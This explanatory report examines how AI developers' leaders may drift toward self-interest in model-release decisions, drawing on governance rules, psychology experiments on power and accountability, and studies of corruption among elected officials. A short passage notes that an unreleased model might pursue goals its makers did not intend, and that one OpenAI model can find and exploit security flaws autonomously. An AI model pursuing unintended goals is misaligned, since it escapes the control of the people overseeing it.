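# Protecting decisions at AI developers from leaders' drift toward self-interest

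## Who decides at an AI developer, and what drift means

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models. At each one, a few people, usually the chief executive and some of the founders, decide when a model goes on sale, who may use it before then, and when work on it stops. Corporate governance is the set of rules and offices that divides this authority and lets some people check others. One of the oldest concerns in the field is that leaders will come to run an organisation for their own benefit. The concern is broader at AI developers than usual, because a bad decision could harm people who own no shares in the company and have never used its products.

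For example, suppose a company has finished training a model, and a test of whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon has given ambiguous results, with some runs crossing the company's danger threshold and others falling short. The safety team wants another month. The sales team has promised customers a date, the company is already paying for the computers that will serve them, and the finance chief expects a shortfall this quarter. Each side has sent a memo to the chief executive, who makes the final decision. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, put a very similar case to investors.

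Real companies work roughly this way. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or a designee, then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk, though the board may reverse the decision. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun to revise the framework. In November, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still described the final decision as the chief executive's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 leaves the "ultimate determination" on risk assessments, and on the release plans that follow from them, to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

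### Where a leader's interest and the public's can part

The decision to release a model is the clearest case. A launch brings revenue, a higher share price and standing, mostly within the year. OpenAI's framework covers harms that start at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few companies could compensate for harm on that scale, so people outside the company would bear most of the loss. Developers already face such choices. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, concerns a model that can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI put the model in its highest danger category for cybersecurity and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release.

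The drawbacks of a pause are immediate and easy to measure, while the benefit, if there is one, is an accident that never happens. OpenAI has said that its pause in training and evaluating its strongest models hurt its competitive position, according to ai-today.org's summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

A company can also use a model privately, without releasing it to customers. Such a model can write the company's code, advise on its strategy or probe other people's systems, and outsiders may not know it exists. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at both companies worry about models they already have in-house. Published rules tend to cover unreleased models less fully than released ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to released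 models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Anthropic's public Risk Reports cover an unreleased model when the company judges that it poses significantly greater risks than the models already reported on, because it might either pursue goals its makers did not intend or automate AI research. For much more capable systems, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls to stop insiders, including the chief executive, from bypassing the company's own usage policy.

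Decisions about what the board is told, who keeps their job and what the rules say get less news coverage, but they can determine the outcome of the next release decision. A chief executive can tell the board only that a model passed a test, or can add that it passed in seven runs out of ten. A chief executive can also replace a head of safety who keeps asking for another month. If a safety rule blocks a launch, the leader may be able to propose a different rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and the Trust elects a majority of the directors.

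A rule change by itself is weak evidence of self-interest. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. One revision gave the trust power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Another reduced how widely the company must share the fully unredacted reports internally, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Detecting self-interest requires looking at the direction of the changes over time and who benefits from them.

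### Leader drift and three other explanations

Power here means control over resources or outcomes that other people depend on. Leader drift is a gradual shift in a leader's choices toward their own wealth, status or control while the stated aims stay the same. A founder who announces that profit now comes first is not drifting in this sense, because the stated aims have changed.

A leader can also drift without lying. The chief executive with the ambiguous test may reason that a careful company ought to stay ahead of careless ones, that staying ahead takes revenue, and that the launch therefore serves safety. That argument may be right. The sign of drift would be that, over the years, such arguments more and more often reach conclusions that also suit the person making them.

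People who hold this power have raised the matter themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the governance of AI companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny", and Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) summarised him as also predicting that so much money and power will tempt leaders to play down risk. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026) reported that Altman, who runs OpenAI, fears a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI. That concentration of power would make it more harmful to everyone else if leaders gave in to the temptation Amodei describes, though neither man's remarks show that any leader has drifted.

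Suppose the chief executive launches the model, and some months later someone uses it for what the test had hinted at. Drift, market pressure, honest error or selection could each explain the launch, and each would call for a different fix.

Market pressure from investors, customers and rivals pushes a company toward profit and speed, whoever leads it. If that pressure explains the launch, a successor would have launched too, so dismissing the chief executive would not solve the problem. The remedy has to reduce what the company loses by delaying. Sharma suggests that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before anyone approves a launch, to find out which expenses would continue and whether the company could afford them. Rules that also bind rivals would help more. In November 2026, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in the company's *People must remain in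 control of the future*, arguing in part that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind the others.

Both companies' rules already take competitors into account. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's rewritten policy allows the company to report that it considers risk across the industry unacceptably high and still decide to proceed.

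A simpler explanation is honest error, meaning that the chief executive misread the test in good faith. An independent trustee with a veto and the same report might well have misread it too, so independence alone does little to prevent this kind of mistake. More runs, a better test and a second opinion from a biologist would help.

Selection means that self-serving people seek power in the first place, or are better at getting it. Such a leader would put their own interests first as readily in their first year as in their tenth. Fixing this means changing who picks the chief executive, what they investigate beforehand, and whether a founder can stay in the post indefinitely. Vetting does much less against drift, because someone who later drifts may have been what they seemed when appointed. To guard against drift, someone who doesn't share the leader's stake, and whose position doesn't depend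 on the leader, has to review each important decision after the appointment.

An observer cannot distinguish these explanations from one launch, but might be able to from a long record. If leaders are making honest errors, they should sometimes hold back harmless models as well as release unsafe ones. If they are responding to market pressure, competing companies should shift together, and the pattern should continue after a change of leader. The effects of selection should be visible from the start of a leader's tenure, while those of drift should grow with time in power as outside conditions stay much the same. In practice these causes mix, and a drifting leader can cite market pressure as a respectable reason for nearly any decision. AI developers are also young and have had few chief executives, so much of the evidence on drift has to come from elsewhere, including laboratory experiments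 on power.

### The parts of a company

Most of the checks on a chief executive rely on ordinary company law. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic, like many large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* places a company's business under the direction of a board of directors. Shareholders elect the directors but, as the online law textbook Open Casebook explains, have no right to manage daily operations. Officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, do the daily work, and the board typically hires them and can fire them. Many chief executives are also directors.

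According to a plain-language Delaware guide, directors owe the company and its shareholders two duties, loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put a personal motive ahead of the company's interests. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, though courts usually step in only for gross negligence. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest and they act carefully and in good faith.

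These duties work much better against some kinds of self-interest than others. When a company buys a building from its own chief executive, the deal is safe from challenge if directors or shareholders with no interest in it approve it knowing the facts, or if it is fair to the company. The duties work less well against an early launch that makes the chief executive richer and more famous, because the shareholders gain too and the people at risk are outside the company. A public benefit corporation (PBC) partly addresses this problem because it is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected.

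Shareholders elect the board, but their share of the votes can differ from their share of the company. Many founders keep control through dual-class shares, a structure in which some shares carry more votes than others. Suppose a founder holds 10 million shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 90 million with one vote each. The founder owns 10% of the company but casts 100 million of the 190 million votes, or about 53%. The difference, about 43 percentage points, is called the voting wedge. With a majority of the votes, the founder can fill the board and, under Delaware's default rule, remove any director without giving a reason. If directors serve staggered terms, however, shareholders can ordinarily remove them only for cause. The company's charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause.

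That last device makes it possible to install a mission guardian, a person or body that can override investors for the sake of the company's stated mission. One version is a nonprofit parent, which has no shareholders to pay and can control a commercial company through the right to choose its directors. According to Stokel-Walker, the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business and can appoint and remove all of that business's directors. However, the same people can sit on both boards, in which case the parent is partly supervising itself.

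Boards also delegate to committees of one or more directors. A committee can exercise most of the board's powers within its field, such as safety, but only as far as the board's resolution or the bylaws allow, and it cannot change the bylaws. So the directors who set up a safety committee can usually decide how much authority it has.

### Five questions about any check

In this report, a checker is any person or body whose job includes reviewing or stopping a leader's decision, such as a director, a committee, a trust or an outside tester. The answers to five questions are a much better guide than a checker's title to whether the checker could have held back the model with the ambiguous test. The questions can be put to every company in the same form.

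1. Who appoints the checker, and who can remove them? People who can lose their place by saying no have a reason to say yes. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. Anthropic's founders helped to choose the first trustees of its trust, which the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker could preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Removal probably matters more than appointment, since a checker who is secure in the post can come to disagree with whoever chose them.

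2. What does the checker see? Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. That is sensible, as no board can rerun every test, but it means that a director can act quite properly on a summary that leaves out the three bad runs. A checker who can demand the raw results, or question the people who ran the test, is much harder to steer.

3. Does anyone ask the checker before the decision? Once customers have built on a model, withdrawing it costs far more than delaying it would have. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily approve a Risk Report first and then share it with the board and the trust. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risk that other developers' systems already pose. OpenAI's leadership can decide without waiting for its advisory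 group.

4. What can the checker block? Some checkers can only advise. Others can halt a release, and a board can dismiss the chief executive. Dismissal sounds like the strongest power of all, but a board that has nothing milder may put up with a long run of doubtful decisions because none of them seems worth a crisis. The scope of a veto matters too, since power over releases does nothing about a model that the company keeps for its own use.

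5. Who outside can enforce the check? If only insiders can insist on a rule, it lasts as long as they want it to. Depending on the company, the outsider might be a shareholder with the right to sue, a regulator, or a state attorney general, such as California's, with whom OpenAI signed a memorandum on the powers of its foundation. Someone whom the model harmed could perhaps sue over the injury, but would generally have no right to make the company follow its own safety policy.

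## Experiments on power and self-serving choices

Researchers can separate drift from selection by assigning power at random. If people who receive power take more for themselves than people who don't, selection cannot explain the difference. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on power, mostly with students, and some have tested whether leaders take less when they expect to have to explain their choices to someone.

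### Power-approach theory

Much of this research starts from power-approach theory, which the psychologists Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed in 2003. They treat power as unequal control over things that people value. *The Dark Side of Leadership* (Rus, 2009) explains the theory through two systems that regulate behaviour. The behavioural approach system governs the pursuit of rewards, while the behavioural inhibition system draws attention to threats and punishment and makes a person hold back.

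According to the theory, power makes people more inclined toward approach because they have more rewards within reach and fewer constraints on pursuing them. Powerful people notice rewards more and pursue them harder. They act with less restraint and pay less attention to what other people think or feel, except when those people can help them reach a goal. People without power are more inclined to watch for trouble. For the ambiguous weapons test, the theory would predict that the chief executive notices the revenue first and the safety researcher notices the bad runs first, even if both read the same memo.

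The theory predicts that the effects of power depend on whether the power is stable or under threat, whether its holder has to account for how they use it, and differences between individuals and cultures, so it does not imply that power always makes people selfish. It also predicts that powerful people behave more consistently, since they have less reason to adapt to the people around them.

Later researchers disagree about the role of stability. Kim's *Built on stone or sand* (2017) concluded that people with stable power behave unethically and people with unstable power do not, which fits the theory. But Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2022), in *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, argue that leaders who fear losing their position may exploit it while they still can, especially where rivalry is intense. Perhaps insecurity makes people careful when good behaviour could save their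 position, and selfish when they expect to lose it anyway. If so, a board's power to dismiss a chief executive could restrain some leaders but lead those who expect dismissal to exploit their position sooner.

### Leaders with real money to divide

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) ran the experiments closest to this question, reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They varied the number of people who depend on the leader and the number of options the leader has, which they treated as the two parts of power.

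They began with a simple model. Let x be how far a leader shifts the payouts in their own favour. Each unit of x gives the leader an extra amount l and costs the followers a larger amount f, so the group as a whole loses. The leader starts with L. The group regards any shift up to n as acceptable. Beyond n, the leader pays a psychological cost, c(p), for each further unit, where p is the leader's power. The leader's overall benefit is then:

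U(x) = L + l·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

Taking more has no cost to the leader up to n. Past n, each further unit is worth l − c(p), so the leader continues only if c(p) is smaller than l. Bendahan and colleagues assume, based on earlier psychology research, that c(p) falls as power rises. A leader can therefore go from respecting the norm to breaking it without changing their opinion of what the norm is, which is close to leader drift. In this simple version, the leader would take as much as possible once c(p) fell below l, because each further unit would still be a net gain.

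For the first experiment, the team recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and appointed 162 of them as leaders at random. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190, and the points were worth real money. The leader could leave this alone, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had a fourth option, which paid them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180. Some had three followers instead of one. The estimated probability that a leader chose one of the two selfish options was:

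| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The probability was twice as high in the most powerful position as in the least powerful. The followers sat in the same room, but nobody knew who was paired with whom.

Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. The fourth option gave leaders more discretion but also tripled the largest prize, so the effect of power is hard to separate from that of temptation. The researchers also kept the total loss constant, so with three followers each one lost only a third as much, and leaders may have felt that they were hurting people less. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and compare it to officials who take a little from every taxpayer. A premature model release could likewise impose a small risk on each of a great many strangers.

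The second experiment added a norm. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked 270 students what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default, 16% chose the even split and 3% chose the selfish option, and everyone heard these results. In the final sample, 168 students then led a group for fifteen rounds, in three stages of five. The researchers randomly assigned 72 of them to gain two more followers in the second stage and the 150-point option in the third. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

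Of the leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of the less powerful but only 19% of the more powerful never chose it in the last two stages. The estimated chance that a more powerful leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% to 39% over successive stages. For less powerful leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

This is good evidence that extra power can make people break a norm they have just endorsed, but weaker evidence of drift. The rise from the first stage to the second fell just short of statistical significance on its own (p = .06), and most of the change came in the third stage, when the bigger prize appeared. The leaders whose power never grew did not become more selfish over the rounds. Observing drift would require a group that held a large, constant amount of power for a long time, and the experiment had no such group. The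 experiment does suggest that the moments when a leader's power expands deserve attention. At an AI developer, a much more capable model could work like the fourth option, because the chief executive would keep the same job title but be able to do much more with it.

### Whether power changes people or frees them

Bendahan and colleagues found that leaders who scored high on the honesty scale of a personality questionnaire behaved better at the start, but they found no sign that honesty reduced the effect of extra power. The effect of power was more than twice as steep among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. The testosterone result has no obvious use in choosing a chief executive, and it comes from one sample of students.

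In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) found that the effect of power on self-interested behavior depends on moral identity, roughly how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful led people with a weak moral identity to act more in their own interest and people with a strong one to act less so. The researchers traced the difference to moral awareness, since feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a choice and those with a weak one less alert.

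The two results could both be true. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, and DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, whereas Bendahan and colleagues gave people control over other people's pay. A sample of 168 leaders is also fairly small for detecting whether a trait changes the effect of power, so honesty may weaken that effect slightly even though the experiment didn't show it. Still, the experiment with real control is closer to a chief executive's situation, so relying on a leader's good character in place of a check would be unwise.

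Other researchers also describe power as something that lets people act on what they already believe. In *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the field, Sturm and Antonakis (2013) noted that power can change people but also frees them to express who they are, so its effects are not predictably bad. In *Leader power and leader self-serving behavior*, Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg (2010) concluded from two experiments and a survey that power determined how strongly leaders acted on their beliefs about good leadership, or on outside cues such as information about performance. Power by itself did not determine whether leaders served themselves. On this account, a leader who thinks bosses should take their share last might take less after a promotion.

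There is some evidence that power alters people as well. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) varied the same two parts of power as Bendahan and colleagues, again with money at stake. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral problems in a less principled way. Mead (2018) proposed that power corrupts by increasing narcissism, particularly a sense of entitlement. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes the experiment, in which 206 people were told that they had the best leadership score. Half then became the "boss" of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, while the other half shared control equally. Because everyone received the same flattering news, flattery alone could not explain a difference between the groups.

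The largest body of data suggests that self-serving choices depend on the person who holds power. In *Perilous and Unaccountable*, Brady, Kakkar and Sivanathan (2024) examined why people with the same authority behave so differently. They distinguished dominance, or gaining rank through force and intimidation, from prestige, or gaining rank because others admire one's skill. Across 13 studies with 26,880 observations, dominant people were more likely to make choices that benefited themselves while others carried the risk. The team preregistered eight of the studies, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

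If dominance also helps people rise, selection is a serious alternative to drift as an explanation of leaders' behaviour. Brady and colleagues also found that dominant people prefer to be held accountable for their results rather than for how they reached them. So a leader who designs their own oversight may sincerely favour a form that restrains them less.

### Having to explain a decision

In these studies, accountability means that a person expects they may have to justify their views or actions to someone else, who either looks only at the result (outcome accountability) or asks how the person decided (process accountability).

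Rus tested whether accountability restrains powerful leaders in an experiment with 82 business students. Each student believed they were leading a team of four on a computer task, though the other three members did not exist. All the leaders could assess their subordinates' work, and half could also use the assessment to reprimand or fire people. The leaders then divided 420 points among the team, and each point they kept gave them an entry in a lottery for €50 prizes. Before the division, half of the leaders were told that the experimenter would interview them about the reasons for their choice, and that the number of points they took was of no interest.

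An equal share would have been 105 points. Powerful leaders kept 149 on average when they expected no interview and 121 when they expected one. Less powerful leaders kept about 124 or 125 either way. The 28-point difference among powerful leaders is a rough estimate because each group had only about twenty people. Expecting an interview could plausibly have reduced their share by as little as 12 points or as much as 44. The result is still striking for such a mild check, since the interviewer could not block the division or punish anyone for it.

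Rus followed this with a survey of 166 British managers with an average of about nine years in management. They reported how powerful they felt, how closely others held them to account, and how often they did things such as taking credit for a subordinate's work. Feeling powerful had almost no connection with self-serving behaviour overall (a correlation of 0.02). But among managers who felt powerful, those who felt more accountable reported less of it, while accountability made no detectable difference among those who felt less powerful. The managers rated their own conduct, and those who shift blame may be the least likely to admit it. *Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) later reported the same pattern across three studies.

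These studies mostly concern dividing a reward. A release decision also puts other people at risk. Economists call this moral hazard when the person deciding is shielded from most of the loss. The usual example is an investment manager on commission, who shares in the gains while the client bears the losses. In *Masters of the universe*, Pitesa and Thau (2013) found that power made self-serving decisions of this kind more likely. Holding people accountable for how they decided, instead of only for the result, made such decisions less likely.

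Results make a poor test here. Suppose nine in ten launches after an ambiguous safety test turn out harmless. A board that looks only at results will approve of nine reckless decisions out of ten, and the chief executive may learn that ambiguous tests can be ignored. In the tenth case, the board will object after the harm has happened. A board that asks what the chief executive knew and considered can object to all ten decisions before the launch.

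Even so, most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, the psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017). He and Jennifer Lerner wrote the standard review of this research in 1999. Accountability helps only if people know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know. They must also be free of pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

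Rus's interview came close to meeting these conditions. The leaders knew about it in advance, had no earlier division to defend and could not tell what the experimenter would consider fair. A chief executive's position is often less favourable. If they have already promised customers a launch date, they are likely to respond to a review by arguing for that date. If they know the directors want the revenue, they can write the memo the directors would like to read. They have more reason to consider objections when they cannot predict the reviewer's opinion.

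Tetlock has also questioned how far the laboratory results apply to real organisations. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list benefits of process accountability, including more thorough information searches, more accurate probability estimates and less continued investment in failing projects. But in most of these experiments, participants did not know which procedures the evaluator approved of, so they had to prepare for any objection. Employees usually do know, so they can follow the approved steps to look careful, even when the steps are bad. A chief executive who has the checklist in advance could settle on a date first and then complete every item.

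The groups in these experiments also differed in more than the kind of accountability they faced. Participants who had to explain their process usually expected an interview, which suggested that the researchers valued their thinking. Participants who answered for results often only received a bonus if they did well. Some of the apparent advantage of process accountability may therefore have come from being treated with respect. Patil and colleagues point out that oversight can backfire when people take it as a sign that others think them lazy or incompetent.

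Outcome accountability has advantages too. In one experiment, it made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks that required them to judge a situation as a whole. In principle, it also leaves people free to find a better method than the official one. A sensible board would want to know both how a release decision was made and what happened next, so that it could improve a process that kept missing dangers. The case for process accountability is strongest where one bad outcome would be intolerable, because learning from results alone could mean suffering that outcome first.

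The choice of audience can also distort people's judgement. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with professionals from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was socially acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. If a chief executive answers mainly to investors, more accountability could therefore mean more market pressure. The question of who appoints and removes the checker, one of the five, matters even when the checker only asks for reasons.

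### Feeling powerful and having power

Many other studies of power try to make people feel powerful without giving them control over anything. In a typical recall task, some participants write about a time when they had power over someone, and others write about a time when someone had power over them or about an ordinary event. The researchers then compare how the groups behave. The method is cheap and lets researchers assign the feeling of power at random.

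Bendahan and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Remembering power may differ from having it when making a decision. Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and play along, which psychologists call a demand effect. The choices that follow are often hypothetical or involve little money. The claims of power-approach theory, including the claim that powerful people are worse at seeing another person's point of view, need the same caution where they rely on such methods.

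The literature has also had a problem with fraud. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a set of reading notes on the forum GreaterWrong, warns readers to check any paper connected with Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data. One such paper, from 2010, reported five studies on whether power makes people more hypocritical. Its lead author, Joris Lammers, says the committee that investigated Stapel cleared it. The notes add that samples in this field tend to be small and mostly made up of Western students.

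Experiments that give people real control deserve more weight, but they also have limits. Bendahan and colleagues ran both of their experiments with business students in Switzerland. Giurge and colleagues used a similar manipulation, but their finding concerns moral reasoning, so it is related to the finding about payouts but isn't a replication of it. Rus's groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The best-supported conclusion is that when people can take from others without having to explain themselves, giving them more power tends to make them take more.

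### From minutes to years

The leaders in the Swiss experiments were about 21 years old on average. The first experiment took about fifteen minutes, and the most successful leader in the second earned $98. An AI executive may hold power for a decade, with billions of dollars at stake and close scrutiny from the rest of the industry.

Some of these differences suggest that the experiments exaggerate the problem. The students were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. They could not get caught, a possibility that Bendahan and colleagues say most real leaders consider. They also did not have to work with their followers the next day. The game gave them a selfish option every round, whereas many decisions in a company offer the leader little personal gain. Younger leaders became selfish faster than older ones in the second experiment, but almost all the participants were students, and the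 researchers were reluctant to draw strong conclusions from this result.

Other differences point the opposite way. In the experiment, the group had just stated its norm, and a selfish choice plainly broke it. An executive's choices are rarely so clear-cut. The students had no staff who depended on their approval and no years of success to make them trust their instincts. They also could not choose or replace their critics, as a chief executive often can.

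Real leaders may also face more accountability than students do, which may improve their thinking. Rus cites an earlier study by Tetlock of American presidents, who reasoned in more complex ways after taking office than before the election. Tetlock attributed this to presidents having to justify their policies to many different groups. Candidates may also simplify what they say to win votes, so their speeches may not show how their thinking changed.

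This evidence is not enough to turn the Swiss percentages into a forecast for a company. A direct test of drift would have to follow the same leaders for years, which no laboratory can do. Records of elected officials who serve several terms come closer to such a test.

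## Corruption among elected officials

Elected officials hold real power for years, and some win it by luck. When two candidates finish a handful of votes apart, they are probably similar in ability, ambition and honesty. If the winner then grows richer than the runner-up, holding office is the most likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design, because they look for a jump in outcomes such as wealth at the point where losing turns into winning. Term limits and random audits allow similar comparisons, because they change officials' incentives for reasons mostly unrelated to their character.

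### Who gets richer in office

Since 2003, candidates for India's state assemblies have had to declare their assets and debts, along with those of their spouses and dependants. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) used these declarations to compare winners with runners-up who ran again at the next election. Winners' wealth grew 3–5% a year faster, and the difference also held in close elections. By a rough calculation, the gain was worth about $20,000 a year, around ten times a typical legislator's official salary.

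The gain was concentrated among officials who had more opportunity to profit from office. In close races in four states known for corruption, winners' wealth grew over 10% a year faster than that of runners-up, while winners in other states had no detectable gain. Ministers also gained more than ordinary members. To check that ministers weren't simply abler, Fisman and colleagues compared them with former ministers who had been re-elected but whose party was no longer in government. The current ministers' wealth still grew nearly 5% a year faster.

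Two elections in the state of Bihar in 2005 provided a further check. No party could form a government after the February vote, so the state voted again that autumn, and some winners and runners-up swapped places. Over the next five years, the wealth of those who won only the second election grew by about 29% a year, compared with 16% for those who won only the first, though this comparison involves just 51 people. In the months between the two elections, when there was no state government to influence, the wealth of winners of close races grew no faster than that of the candidates they had beaten.

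First-time winners gained nothing compared with runners-up, while sitting members who won again gained more than 12% a year, which looks like drift. However, part of that gap arose because sitting members who lost did badly afterwards, perhaps for lack of good prospects outside politics. The study's main weakness is that it covers only declared wealth, and only candidates who ran again. Bhavnani, in *Corruption Among India's Politicians*, found a similar gain of 4–6% a year but called the results modest and statistically fragile. Only 4–9% of winners had gained more than they could plausibly have earned legally, so a minority may account for much of the average.

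A later study, *The Private Gains from Political Office* (Bastos 2025), examined more than 10,000 mayoral elections in Brazil between 2008 and 2024. Overall, the wealth of mayors and runners-up grew at about the same rate, 11–12% a year. But mayors' wealth grew 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points a year faster in municipalities with weak oversight and poor administration, and 6 to 8 points faster in places without a local radio news station. Mayors in well-supervised and badly supervised places had similar backgrounds, which is some evidence that the gap does not come from different kinds of people winning office. However, radio stations and oversight councils were not assigned at random, so other differences between the places could contribute. Bastos also cites studies finding that local councillors gained about €1,000 a year in Finland and nothing in Sweden.

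### An extra term for the mayor

*Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) is the closest thing to a direct test of drift. It studies the effect of time in office itself, using building contracts from 2000 to 2005 in Italy, where towns have to award such contracts by auction. A municipal engineer sets a maximum price, and firms bid by offering a discount on it. The study compares towns where the mayor had narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor had narrowly lost to a newcomer.

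An extra term for a mayor reduced the number of bidders by about 11% and the winning discount by about 6%. The share of a town's contracts going to its top firm rose from an average of 22% to roughly 28%. The direct cost was small, at about €3,400 on an average contract of €540,000. Winning firms were also more often local, but that result is not statistically significant after controlling for differences between towns, mayors and contracts.

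A change in the law allowed a second test. In March 1993, Italy limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that had already started. Mayors first elected shortly before the reform could therefore serve one more term than those first elected shortly after. By this comparison, an extra term meant 17% fewer bidders, a 10% smaller discount and a 37% rise in the top firm's share. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it likely that long tenure made the auctions worse.

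Whether corruption was the cause is less clear. Coviello and Gagliarducci have no direct evidence that any mayor did anything wrong, and experienced mayors might have been paying more for builders who had proved reliable. But longer-serving mayors' projects finished about a month later for each extra term, and in most of the tests their towns also got worse prices on standard goods and services, where quality varies less.

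Coviello and Gagliarducci think collusion the best explanation, and their model of it does not require anyone's character to change. A mayor is either willing to take bribes from the start or never willing. Each term, a willing mayor meets a contractor at random, who may or may not be willing to pay. If a fraction q of contractors would pay, and the mayor keeps a partner once they have found one, the chance that the mayor has a partner after t terms is:

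1 − (1 − q)^t

If three contractors in ten would pay, the chance that the mayor has met one of them is 30% after one term, 51% after two and 66% after three. The mayor's choices become steadily more self-serving, which fits the definition of leader drift, but the cause is a growing circle of contacts. Choosing a mayor who seems more honest might not help much, because a mayor willing to take payment does little harm at first. Limiting how long the same people deal with each other would help more.

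Mayors also gained influence over the person who ran the auctions. The mayor appoints this manager from the town's staff, and newly elected mayors often replaced the existing manager. With each extra term, the share of auctions run by a single manager rose by about a fifth. A check can therefore weaken over time under the same formal rules if the person it is meant to restrain chooses who carries it out.

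### When the next election is the last

In Brazil, mayors can serve only two terms in a row, and in 2003 the federal government began to audit how randomly chosen municipalities spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the audit reports to estimate how much each municipality had lost to rigged contracts, inflated invoices and diverted funds. Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less than mayors in their second term, a difference of about $55,000 for an average municipality.

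Ferraz and Finan explain this with a model in which, as in the Italian one, some mayors are corrupt from the start. Suppose such a mayor can gain r by betraying the voters, who will notice and elect someone else. Another term would bring an average illicit gain of μ plus E, the pleasure of holding office. The mayor discounts both by a factor δ, because they lie in the future, and behaves honestly only if:

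r ≤ δ(μ + E)

A corrupt mayor in the final term has no further term to protect, so he or she takes whatever is offered. To an observer, this would look like a good mayor becoming corrupt, but only the incentive has changed. The model also assumes that the largest temptations are worth more than another term, so the threat of removal doesn't deter the mayor from taking them.

The main alternative explanation for the gap in corruption is that second-term mayors have had more practice and have already won re-election once. Ferraz and Finan still found the gap when they compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had as much political experience, and with first-term mayors who went on to win again. They could not fully rule out that mayors learn to steal, but the gap nearly disappeared in places with local media or a public prosecutor, which is hard to explain if mayors just get better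 at stealing.

Brazilian voters acted on what audits revealed. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006) compared municipalities audited before an election with those audited afterwards. The audits cut the sitting mayor's chance of re-election by about 20%, and by more where there was a local radio station.

Italian mayors in their last permitted term did no worse than others, and their auctions attracted about 10% more bidders. Of these mayors, 46% went on to win another post in the same town's government, such as a council seat, so they still needed voters' support. This would explain the apparent conflict with the Brazilian result. A term limit therefore removes the incentive to behave well only if the official has nothing more to gain from the people they serve.

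Corruption may be worst when officials expect either to leave soon or to stay for a long time. Coviello and Gagliarducci cite research on unofficial payments by Mexican firms that found this pattern, with milder corruption in between. This could help explain why laboratory researchers disagree about whether secure or insecure leaders behave worse.

### Audits and neighbours

Because Brazil chose which municipalities to audit by lottery, researchers could also test whether audits change later behaviour. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, found that an audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the saving at about 567,000 reais per municipality a year, including the effect on neighbouring places.

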